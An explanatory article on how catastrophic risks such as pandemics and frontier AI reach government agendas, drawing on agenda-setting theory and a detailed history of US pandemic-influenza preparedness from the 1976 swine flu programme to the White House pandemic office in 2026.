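# How catastrophic-risk concerns such as pandemics and AI enter national policy agendas

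## How a risk reaches a government's agenda

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, such as a severe pandemic. Existential risk is a narrower term for a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Scientists, officials and campaigners have warned governments about both for decades, but governments have acted on few of the warnings. Since 2000, however, the United States, South Korea and Britain have each made pandemics part of national planning. In the 2020s, Britain, the United States and China have done something similar with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only part of what these governments built has lasted.

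Since the 1980s, political scientists have asked why officials take up some problems and not others. They worked mostly on ordinary subjects, such as health insurance, transport and oil spills, but much of the vocabulary for discussing catastrophic risk comes from their work. Their ideas fit catastrophic risk imperfectly, for reasons that the American legal scholars Richard Posner and Jonathan Wiener have set out.

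### What an agenda is, and why it is short

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the usual definition of a policy agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). It is "the list of subjects or problems to which government officials" are paying serious attention at a given time, as quoted in *Agendas and Agenda Setting*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges. Kingdon also distinguished a smaller "decision agenda" of items on which officials are about to decide. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979 with people in and around the US federal government, plus 23 case studies, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

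A government's agenda is short because attention and resources are limited, and cabinets and legislatures can meet only so often. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats this constraint as common to global, national and local policymakers. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, including civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. One of them, a former government researcher, compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs" and attributed the neglect of long-term risks to "bandwidth" as much as to power politics, which would mean that a warning can fail even when nobody opposes it.

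### Three streams and a window

Kingdon's own explanation, now known as multiple streams, starts from the observation that problems, solutions and political conditions develop largely apart from one another.

In the problem stream, a condition that people have tolerated becomes a problem that officials think they should address. A worsening statistic, a disaster or a spillover from a neighbouring field can cause this change. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government circulate, criticise and revise proposals, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with the specialists' values. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

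A government can act on a risk when the problem is recognised, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. Kingdon called the short period when all three coincide a policy window. A new government or a sudden crisis may open one. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try and fail, when the people in key posts change, or when nobody has a usable proposal. Drafting a good proposal takes longer than most windows stay open, so the solution usually has to exist before the window opens.

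One of Kingdon's cases is the health maintenance organization. In 1970 the Nixon administration faced rising costs in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and wanted a health initiative of its own. Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota physician, recommended prepaid group practice to its officials. Under this arrangement, patients pay a fixed sum in advance and the practice bears the cost of their care. Such plans had existed for decades, and the worry about cost was also old, but the administration now needed something to propose. Ellwood renamed the plans health maintenance organizations, Nixon proposed them to Congress in 1971, and an act to promote them became law in 1973.

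### The people who make the connection

Ellwood was a policy entrepreneur, meaning a person or group that invests time, money or reputation to get a problem taken up and its solution adopted. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) traces a large literature to Kingdon's description of such people as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". They may be elected politicians, officials, lobbyists or private citizens. They find an unmet need, choose a solution, take on the personal or political risk of promoting it, and assemble a team to get it adopted. Drawing on the political scientist Paul Cairney, Petridou and colleagues write that to succeed, entrepreneurs need a persuasive story about the problem, a moment when policymakers are willing to listen, and a solution that is available before they draw attention to the problem.

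Most studies of policy entrepreneurs cover people who succeeded. An exception is Patrick Dunleavy's 1990 account of the Westland affair, a British political crisis of the mid-1980s over the rescue of a failing helicopter manufacturer. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, pushed his own rescue plan, lost, and resigned from the cabinet. In the interpretation Dunleavy favours, Heseltine put his career ahead of the public good, and his campaign helped cause the crisis. An advocate's skill and persistence therefore don't show that the cause is good, and this applies equally to people who warn of catastrophe.

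### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, relatively rare event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem almost simultaneously. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community. Thomas Birkland gave Kingdon's loose term this strict definition in *After Disaster* (1997) and applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

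Congress had debated a general federal law on oil-spill liability since the 1970s without passing one. The issue became urgent when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Much of the act's content came from bills that were already years old.

An event has this effect largely because advocates can present it as evidence that somebody failed to prevent it or limit the damage. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in a policy field, and that interest groups often try to widen or contain the debate afterwards. Their success depends partly on who already works in the field.

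Petridou and colleagues distinguish "fast-burning" crises, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, from "creeping" ones, which have a long incubation and no clear end. They cite Dana Dolan's work on drought and climate change, where the slow onset leaves room for disputes over what the problem is, and governments return to familiar remedies. A technology whose dangers grow gradually could produce the same disputes.

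### Long quiet, sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones sought to explain why most policies barely change for years and then a few change a great deal at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

They attribute the quiet years to the small community of specialists, officials and interest groups that runs most fields without much outside attention. Its members share a "policy image", a usually flattering way of describing what they do. Change comes when critics spread a less flattering image and take the dispute to a new venue, such as a court, a state government or a rival committee of the legislature. Each new participant then attracts others, so attention grows quickly.

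American civilian nuclear power is their best-known example. In the 1950s, a few bodies, chiefly the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress, governed the industry, which the public associated with progress. Over the following years, critics raised concerns about safety and waste before courts, regulators and other committees. Congress broke up the commission in 1974. Orders for new reactors had already collapsed by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident cannot have started the industry's decline.

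Kingdon's account better explains why a government acted in a particular month, while Baumgartner and Jones better explain the decades before, and in their account most subjects are normally neglected. They also observed that bursts of attention tend to leave institutions behind. If that holds for catastrophic risk, creating a durable office during the burst may matter more than how much attention the risk receives.

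### Why rare catastrophes fit badly

All of these routes depend on something happening that people can see. Wiener (2016) calls the resulting difficulty the "tragedy of the uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, many users each have a reason to overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, until it collapses. That damage is gradual and repeated, so societies can learn from it and set limits, but they cannot learn this way from rare catastrophes. Wiener's paper of the same name gives three sources of neglect. People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and there are none for rare catastrophes (the "unavailability heuristic"). Concern does not rise in proportion to the number of possible deaths ("mass numbing"). The threat of punishment or lawsuits deters too little when the losses would exceed anything a culprit could pay, or when there might be no court left to hear the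 case.

Wiener concluded that the best argument for acting in advance is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. He also noticed that experts worry more than the public about these rare hazards, though the public often worries more about vivid, familiar ones. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that losses from catastrophes tend to be "fat-tailed", meaning that the largest losses can far exceed typical ones, so past events are a poor guide to the next.

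Posner, then a federal appeals judge, came to the subject through economics and argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments were doing too little about several low-probability disasters. His Project Syndicate column *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, written a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, briefly explained why. If a tsunami that kills 250,000 people happens about once a century, it kills an average of 2,500 people a year, enough to justify a moderately priced warning system. But a politician with a few years in office will probably be gone before it happens. Officials with many matters to attend to also ignore any risk below a high threshold, and a small country may wait for a richer one to pay.

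The 2005 flooding of New Orleans illustrates the problem of short political terms. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) cites an Army engineers' estimate that put the probability of such a flood at 0.33% a year, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years but only about 1.3% over a four-year term. A mayor who expects to stand down in four years can therefore sensibly reach a different conclusion, based on self-interest, from one based on the city's interests over thirty years.

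Posner also proposed a test of whether a government is spending enough. Divide annual spending on a risk by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the annual probability at which that spending would equal the expected loss:

implied probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the disaster happens

Dividing what a government spends each year on preventing a catastrophe by the loss it would cause gives the annual probability implied by that spending. If the best scientific estimate is far higher, spending is probably too low. NASA, for example, was at one time spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids. A two-kilometre asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people, valued at $2 million each, would cause a loss of $3 quadrillion, so the implied probability was about 1 in 800 million a year. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, about three thousand times greater.

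*The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, accepts its conclusion about asteroids but criticizes its general method. The ratio of spending to loss takes no account of what extra money would achieve. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however large the loss. More exactly, if a 1% increase in spending cuts the probability by *a* per cent, the best ratio is *a* times the probability, which equals the probability only when *a* is 1. Parson was harsher about Posner's decision to value a life at only $50,000 where the chance of death was below one in a million. These faults may not matter much to the claim that a risk deserves more study than it gets, but they matter a good deal to a treasury official who has to decide how much to spend.

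In his list of risks, Posner set aside natural pandemics, even one like the influenza of 1918, as too small to count as true catastrophes, and hostile superintelligent machines as needing decades of further science. A year later, he included the 1918 influenza among the catastrophic risks in his column. Posner was still unsure where to draw the line just after writing a book on the neglect of catastrophe, so it is not surprising that ministries are unsure too.

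Four features of these risks make it harder for them to reach the agenda by the routes that Kingdon, Birkland, and Baumgartner and Jones described. There is no recent experience of them, so either no focusing event occurs or the first one is the catastrophe itself. They also lack Birkland's definable community of victims, because the people who would die in a future disaster do not know who they are and so do not organize or lobby. The benefit of success is an event that does not happen, which voters seldom reward. *Getting around to disaster prevention*, in Maclean's, also reports Posner's point that people postpone costly precautions most readily when repair afterwards looks feasible and no one can put an objective probability on the danger.

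The fourth obstacle is the way governments divide their work. Each department or agency is typically responsible for a single hazard, or one aspect of it. A severe pandemic affects hospitals, schools, borders and food supply at once, and a health ministry controls only the first. Nathan and Hyams found that global catastrophic risk tends to be overlooked, almost by accident. One of their interviewees, a United Nations policy lead on health security, described a health official who asked a treasury for "preparedness" money (for plans, stocks, staff and powers put in place before an emergency) and was asked what the return would be. Budget officials have no standard definition of preparedness. Another interviewee thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to the language they already use.

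Rare risks are not always neglected. Research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others shows that people sometimes exaggerate them, particularly the ones they dread. Wiener (2005), in a review of *Catastrophe*, made this point and added two practical difficulties. The lower the probability a government is willing to consider, the more disasters it can imagine, and it cannot prepare for all of them. Precautions can also create new dangers. For example, a failed attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit. Officials may therefore have a good reason not to act on a particular warning, but it is harder for them to answer the criticism that they have no procedure for comparing warnings.

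### Alarm and neglect in health budgets

Outbreaks recur, so public health has had more chances to learn than most fields, yet attention still fades. People who work on health security often call this a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens the public, and the legislature votes emergency money. Agencies buy drugs and equipment and hire staff on short contracts. After the outbreak ends, the drugs expire, the contracts run out, and governments must again fund preparedness from the annual budget, alongside services that patients use every day.

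The economist Anthony Downs described a similar sequence in 1972, using environmental policy as his main example. In his "issue-attention cycle", the public discovers a problem and is alarmed by it but confident that it can be solved. People then realise how much solving it would cost and gradually lose interest, even if the problem remains.

A senior epidemiologist and government adviser told Nathan and Hyams that Public Health England and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found it "very hard" to get sustainable funding from year to year. The adviser said these agencies work on the health of whole populations, while politicians treat each emergency as an unpredictable, exceptional event. In late 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, the adviser predicted that the world would turn to pandemic preparedness after a pandemic, as the United States had turned to homeland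 security after it was attacked. The adviser was one of a small, non-random sample, from which Nathan and Hyams do not claim to generalise.

### Five signs of uptake

Attention to a risk comes and goes, so it is a poor measure of whether a government has taken up that risk. Five signs show this more fully.

| Sign | What counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from leaders | A president, prime minister or senior minister speaks about the risk or gives it meeting time | Whether anyone will do anything |
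| Stated policy | The government publishes a strategy, plan or formal commitment | Who will pay, and who will do the work |
| Money | A legislature or treasury assigns funds to the purpose | Whether the funds will recur next year |
| A responsible body | An office, agency or named official has the risk as its job | Whether it has staff and powers, and whether the next government can close it |
| A statute | A law imposes duties or grants powers | Whether anyone funds or enforces it |

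People who group speeches, budgets and laws together as "action" tend to overrate speeches, because speeches are the easiest to find. The signs in the table also don't always appear in order, and funding can come without a leader's attention. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, and a significant sum went to research on the ethics of one catastrophic risk. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the subject nor understood it.

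Counting statutes alone can overstate a government's progress on a risk, as the case of asteroids shows. In 2005 Congress required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across within fifteen years. The law brought little new money at first, and NASA had found fewer than half of these objects by the 2020 deadline.

### Good explanations, poor forecasts

The main weakness of all these theories is that they explain well afterwards but predict poorly. They are hard to prove wrong because they identify a cause only after its effect has appeared. Petridou and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance whether an event will become a focusing event. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, adds that such events work differently at different times and in different policy fields.

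The multiple streams framework is especially easy to fit to events after the fact. A researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a political opening that preceded a law, and can explain the absence of a law by saying that one of the three was missing. The concept of the policy entrepreneur can be misused in the same way. Petridou and colleagues note that scholars often use individual agency to account for whatever change structural factors leave unexplained. Other critics object that Kingdon put too much weight on passing circumstances and too little on constitutions, parties and permanent interests, which change slowly and shape agendas throughout.

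Some parts of the theories can be tested. Researchers can use dated documents to establish whether a proposal existed before the event that supposedly inspired it. They can also look for comparable events after which nothing changed, but they have done less of this because laws are better documented than warnings that officials read and did not act on.

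## The United States and pandemic influenza

Two American presidents, Gerald Ford in March 1976 and George W. Bush in November 2005, asked Congress for emergency money to prepare for an influenza pandemic that had not begun. Ford's health secretary gave him a new history of the 1918 influenza, and Bush read a different one on holiday. Ford's programme ended within a year. Bush's led to a law and an agency that still pays for vaccines, although much of his plan faded. Congress later required the White House to have a pandemic office, which stood empty from mid-2025 until July 2026.

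### Fort Dix, 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began reporting respiratory illness. One of them refused a hospital bed, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12, the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in samples from him and three other men.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) is the fullest account of what followed. Joseph Califano, the health secretary of the next administration, commissioned the study from Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. Their witnesses already knew how the affair had ended, so the two men sought at least three versions of each meeting.

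CDC scientists had several reasons to worry. The virus appeared to have passed between people, which nobody had reported on this scale since the 1920s. People under 50 probably had no antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and similar changes had preceded the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Specialists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. But the outbreak seemed to have stopped. Investigators eventually counted thirteen sick men and up to 500 infected recruits at Fort Dix, but found no spread to other camps, to New Jersey civilians or abroad.

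CDC's outside advisers on vaccines, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, met on March 10. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss this at the meeting and only told Neustadt and Fineberg afterwards. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. CDC's director, David Sencer, chaired the meeting, and he and his staff had already dismissed a stockpile. A vaccine takes about two weeks to give protection, and they thought air travellers would spread the virus across the country before clinics could catch up.

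### The memo that reached Ford

Sencer then wrote a nine-page memo for the White House. He called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility", mentioned 1918 near the top, and described the choice as "go or no go". Manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed a decision within about two weeks to secure enough eggs. Sencer offered four options, and Neustadt and Fineberg thought he had framed three of them for rejection. The fourth was to buy vaccine for the whole population and inject 213 million people in three months, at a cost of $134 million.

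The warnings became more severe as they reached more senior officials. On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable a pandemic was, and an official replied that the probability was unknown. Mathews took this to mean that it was above zero, and he thought no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the odds had seemed too low to act on. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". He had presented a possibility as a forecast and assumed that a virus that spread like that of 1918 would also be as deadly.

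Some officials had doubts. Budget examiners suspected that CDC was exaggerating, but they had little contact with the specialists and never learned of Alexander's question, so they challenged the cost estimate instead. James Cavanaugh, a White House aide, asked whether the government could order the vaccine first and decide later how to distribute it. Someone at the health department told him that the virus would spread too fast by jet for the government to wait.

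By the time Ford met his advisers on March 22, rejecting the proposal had become politically dangerous. If he refused, the memo would probably leak, and a later outbreak would make it look as though he had put money ahead of lives. One participant remembered thinking, "That memo's a gun to our head." Ford asked to hear from outside scientists first. Two days later he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the polio vaccines. Every hand went up when he asked for a show of hands, and a long silence followed when he asked for objections. Alexander was not there, because nobody had proposed inviting him. That afternoon Ford announced that he would ask for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

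Sencer had combined the decision to manufacture the vaccine with the decision to use it, although only manufacture faced the egg deadline. Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited until the autumn to see whether the disease returned before starting vaccinations, which is roughly what Alexander had in mind. Neustadt and Fineberg count this commitment to "deciding more than had to be decided" among the programme's chief faults.

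The memo only partly explains Ford's decision. He told Neustadt and Fineberg, "I would always rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." Mathews offered to make the announcement in his place, but Ford preferred to do it himself. Ford was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, but Neustadt and Fineberg found no partisan motive. They thought several officials and scientists had long wanted a chance to show what preventive medicine could do, and that swine flu gave it to all of them at the same time.

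### Forty million injections

Congress approved the money in April. The manufacturers' insurers then refused to cover a mass vaccination, and the programme nearly collapsed before Congress passed a law in August that moved the legal risk to the federal government. By then the programme had shown all five signs of uptake in less than five months.

Vaccination began on October 1. Ten days later three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after receiving their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. Investigators found nothing wrong with the vaccine, and the states soon resumed vaccinating. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous flu season. The disease hardly appeared, and doctors found only one case, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

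In late November a Minnesota doctor reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's vaccination programme, called the CDC, where the doctor on duty showed no interest in a single case. Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the same complication. Within a week he knew of three more patients, one of whom had died, and other cases soon came in from Alabama and New Jersey. Ford agreed to suspend the programme on December 16.

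By January, CDC's figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times more likely. The risk was still small, at about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million vaccinated people, that would mean roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government would almost certainly have accepted such a risk in a severe pandemic, but it could not justify continuing the vaccinations without one.

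Ford's spending looks more reasonable by Posner's test than it did in the newspapers at the time. The $135 million was worth about $450 million in 2004 prices, when Posner wrote. A million deaths, at the $2 million each that he used for asteroids, would be a loss of $2 trillion, so the spending implied a probability of about 1 in 4,400. The lowest probability that Neustadt and Fineberg mention is higher, at 1 in 2,500 (a 2% chance of spread multiplied by a 2% chance of 1918-like severity). Buying the vaccine was therefore a reasonable bet even for a sceptic, if it would have prevented most of the deaths, but vaccinating healthy people before the disease had reappeared was harder to defend.

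Califano had Sencer replaced in early 1977. When he had to decide whether to release vaccine for a different strain, he held the expert discussion in public, with television cameras present. The mass programme never restarted.

### Clinton and a novel

Bill Clinton's interest in biological attack also came partly from a thriller, Richard Preston's *The Cobra Event*, about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Clinton read it in early 1998 and asked officials how realistic it was. Later that year he sought money for a national stock of drugs and vaccines, which still exists as the Strategic National Stockpile. The novel drew his attention to work that officials had been doing since a Japanese sect released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

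### What moved Bush in 2005

The story about Bush is similar and better documented. In the summer of 2005 he read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. According to Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005*, an ABC News report from the first months of Covid-19, he gave the book to Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, and told her the country needed a national strategy. Townsend, who was busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, was doubtful. Bush answered that the nation needed the plan even if no pandemic came while they were in office.

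Townsend told this story fifteen years later, when it reflected well on the administration she had served. The report's description of the book as an advance copy looks wrong, because Barry's history had been on sale since early 2004. But accounts from 2005 support the core of the story. In November of that year, Bush's staff told TIME that he had started the book in July and finished it at his Texas ranch. A month earlier, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Not just for the birds* had given his summer reading most of the credit for Washington's sudden interest in flu.

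Other events could also explain why pandemic influenza entered the US policy agenda. H5N1, a bird flu virus, infected 18 people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed six. It returned in late 2003, and by November 2005 it had infected more than 120 people in Southeast Asia and killed over 60. Another new virus, SARS, spread from China to nearly 30 countries in 2003. In October 2004, British regulators suspended the licence of a vaccine factory in Liverpool, and the United States lost about half of its expected flu vaccine for that winter.

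The health department had also published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004, almost a year before Bush read Barry's history. The plan covered surveillance, vaccines, antiviral drugs and the duties of the states, all of which reappeared in Bush's strategy, so the book cannot have been the source of those proposals. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream had produced a solution before the president looked for one.

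The attacks of 2001 had made President George W. Bush's cabinet more receptive to warnings about a pandemic. Five people died that autumn after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Tom Bossert, who worked in the Bush White House, told Good Morning America that after the plane and anthrax attacks, raising such scenarios no longer seemed fantastical.

Bush was already interested in pandemic flu when Hurricane Katrina struck at the end of August 2005, but the hurricane probably affected what happened next. Critics were attacking the federal response to the flooding of New Orleans, and TIME judged the flu issue well suited to a president "struggling to regain his political footing". Congress had the same reason to look prepared. The Senate approved $3.9 billion for flu in September, before the White House had asked for anything on that scale, and Democrats were offering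 plans of their own.

This evidence suggests that Barry's book led the president to take up pandemics that summer, and that his busy aides had to follow. The book doesn't account for the plan, and it probably doesn't account for most of the money. Some federal programme was likely anyway, because the Senate was acting on its own and other governments were writing pandemic plans that year. A history like Barry's may also matter because it supplies the vivid example that Wiener found missing for rare disasters.

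### The $7.1 billion request

Bush announced his strategy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) on November 1, 2005. In *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response* (2005), he said there was no evidence that a pandemic was imminent and set three goals: to detect outbreaks anywhere in the world, to stockpile drugs and speed up vaccine production, and to get every level of government ready to respond. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) listed the parts of the request.

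| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Growing vaccine in cell cultures instead of eggs | $2.8 billion |
| Buying influenza vaccines | $1.519 billion |
| Stockpiling antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
| Preparing federal, state and local government | $644 million |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks abroad | $251 million |

Almost 90% of the money was for vaccines and drugs. Only $100 million was for helping states finish and rehearse their plans, although state and local health departments would have to give most of the injections.

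Bush's officials avoided the two worst problems of the 1976 swine flu program, whether or not they had it in mind. They proposed to store enough H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people and to vaccinate nobody until a pandemic began. Bush also asked Congress at the outset to protect manufacturers from lawsuits, which Ford's officials had not considered until insurers refused to provide coverage. By 2005 only one company was making influenza vaccine in the United States.

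Congress gave President George W. Bush most of what he wanted. It appropriated about $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion in June 2006. The December law also included protection from lawsuits.

Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called the strategy "several years too late". She had a point, since eight years had passed since the deaths in Hong Kong and Congress's auditors had been asking for a finished federal plan since 2000. H5N1 did not go on to start a pandemic, so the delay did no measurable harm.

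In the spring of 2009, a different virus, another swine flu (H1N1), spread around the world and tested the preparations. Manufacturers still relied mainly on eggs to make flu vaccine, and most of the American supply arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. American regulators did not license a flu vaccine made from cell culture until 2012.

Cabinet officials rehearsed their roles for about three years after Bush's speech. Good Morning America reported that the government then left large parts of the plan unfinished or shelved them. Bossert said this happened because preparedness needs an annual budget, institutions that can outlive an administration, and experienced leaders, and a change of president can remove any of these.

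### BARDA

One part of the effort did get an annual budget and an institution. In December 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act. The act created the post of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response in the health department and, under that official, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA).

BARDA supports medical products that companies have little commercial reason to finish developing. A promising vaccine against anthrax or a rare influenza will have few buyers unless there is an attack or an outbreak, and the late stages of testing are the most expensive. BARDA pays for those stages, helps build manufacturing capacity and buys some of the products. Congress renewed the 2006 act under a Democratic president in 2013 and a Republican one in 2019. In 2020 BARDA financed much of the American effort to develop and buy Covid-19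 vaccines. Parts of the act expired in September 2023, but the agency continued to operate because Congress kept funding it.

### An office in the White House

Presidents have also tried to run pandemic preparedness from the White House, because it involves many departments. Bush had a special assistant for biological defence on his Homeland Security Council. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, Barack Obama's staff set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military affairs.

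In May 2018 John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, merged that directorate with the staff who worked on weapons proliferation. Beth Cameron, its first head, later argued that the change had left the government slower to react to Covid-19. Tim Morrison, who led the merged group, replied that its experts and duties had remained. There is no way to test whether the old directorate would have reacted faster. The administration also seems to have had little use for inherited plans. Obama's officials left a "playbook" for the first weeks of an outbreak, and according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), Trump's officials were briefed on it and then set it aside.

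Joe Biden restored the directorate in January 2021. Congress then tried to make such an office harder to abolish by passing a law in December 2022 that required a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. Goodman's CNN report, *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office*, describes the law as a response to the mistakes of the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress also passed an act on catastrophic risk as a whole in December 2022.

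The Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general and physician. The administration's announcement, published in HS Today as *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, described the office as permanent. The office took over the White House teams on Covid-19 and mpox, and had to send Congress a review every two years and a longer outlook every five. A former co-leader wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that it had also mapped all government spending on vaccines, tests and drugs for emergencies and led the domestic response to bird flu.

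### Empty desks in 2025

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, bird flu was spreading among American poultry and dairy cattle. Until then, the pandemic office had held regular meetings where agencies compared their plans for the outbreak. The new administration appointed no director for the office, and the six staff members it inherited had all left by the end of June.

According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a July 2026 news report, Trump appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead the office. The former co-leader says that this appointment never happened and that Parker ran the National Security Council's biosecurity directorate instead. She is better placed to know than NOTUS, though hardly neutral. In both accounts, Parker resigned and the White House then had no senior official whose main job was pandemics.

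The office got a new head only after outbreaks of measles in the United States, hantavirus on a cruise ship, and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In early July 2026 the administration chose Sara Brenner, a physician on loan from the health department, to fill the post. It also sent Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola epidemic, to the National Security Council. At its peak in 2024, the office had employed 15 people according to NOTUS, or more than 20 according to its former co-leader. One former official told NOTUS that nobody could run it "as an army of one". The White House responded that three of its councils were working together on pandemic preparedness with the agencies.

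This arrangement may not last either, because Brenner has since been given a full-time job elsewhere in the government. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed her as the office's director in November 2026, and listed the post of global health security coordinator as vacant. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* reported that the administration made her acting head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on November 30.

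Unfilled posts also slow policy. In 2025 Trump ordered a pause in research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave his science office up to 180 days to issue new rules. The rules had not appeared by July 2026, and a former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible for them.

### Vaccines, grants and stockpiles

The largest change in vaccine policy came in August 2025, when the health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled about $500 million of BARDA contracts for mRNA vaccines (BioSpace, *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back*). These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make a piece of the virus. Because manufacturers don't have to grow them in eggs or cell cultures, mRNA vaccines come closer than anything available in 2005 to meeting Bush's goal of vaccine for every American within six months. Kennedy argued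 that they protect poorly against respiratory infections, and the department put money into older whole-virus methods. Exactly a year after the cancellations, the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu.

Some patients have had trouble getting it paid for. Most private insurers do not have to cover a vaccine in full until the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which Sencer chaired in 1976, recommends it. Kennedy replaced the committee's members, a federal judge blocked key changes on procedural grounds, and the committee stopped issuing recommendations. According to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*, a recommendation in January 2027 might not oblige insurers to pay until January 2029.

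Funding for research and local health departments also fell. Erin Abramsohn, a former CDC official, estimates in Truthout's *Experts Sound the Alarm* that states and communities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic funds since January 2025, and that NIH has ended or paused $2.3 billion in grants on Covid-19, vaccines and pandemic preparedness. Much of the $11.4 billion was emergency money from the Covid-19 years, which the department withdrew on the grounds that the pandemic was over, and courts blocked part of the withdrawal. The money would have run out eventually, and without it local departments return to their ordinary budgets.

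Managers at the NIH institute for infectious diseases told staff to remove the words "preparedness" and "biodefense" from the institute's website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that the administration was correcting Biden's "damaging" approach of long lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The administration has also ended American membership of the World Health Organization, which was Bush's partner in detecting outbreaks abroad.

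Other parts of preparedness have continued, and one has grown. In August 2025 Trump ordered the health department to choose 26 essential drugs and store a six-month supply of their active ingredients (Eglovitch, 2025, *President Trump signs executive order to fill the strategic stockpile*). BARDA is still awarding contracts. In September, Emergent BioSolutions (2026) announced one worth about $24 million for anthrax vaccine. In October, IAVI (2026), a non-profit research organisation, announced $36 million for a vaccine against the Ebola species then spreading in the Congo, where doctors had confirmed more than 10,000 cases and nearly 4,900 deaths.

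### Why BARDA outlasted the offices

BARDA has survived four changes of president. The White House offices have been much less durable. Trump's staff eliminated one through a merger in 2018 and let two lose all their staff in 2025. BARDA's creation by statute doesn't explain the difference in the most recent case, because a statute also required the pandemic office. Congress can require a president to have an office, but it has few practical ways to make him staff it.

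BARDA has its own budget line, career employees and multi-year contracts, so closing it would take a deliberate and visible act. Much of a White House office's staff consists of appointees who leave with the president and officials on loan from other departments, so a new president can end the office simply by not replacing them.

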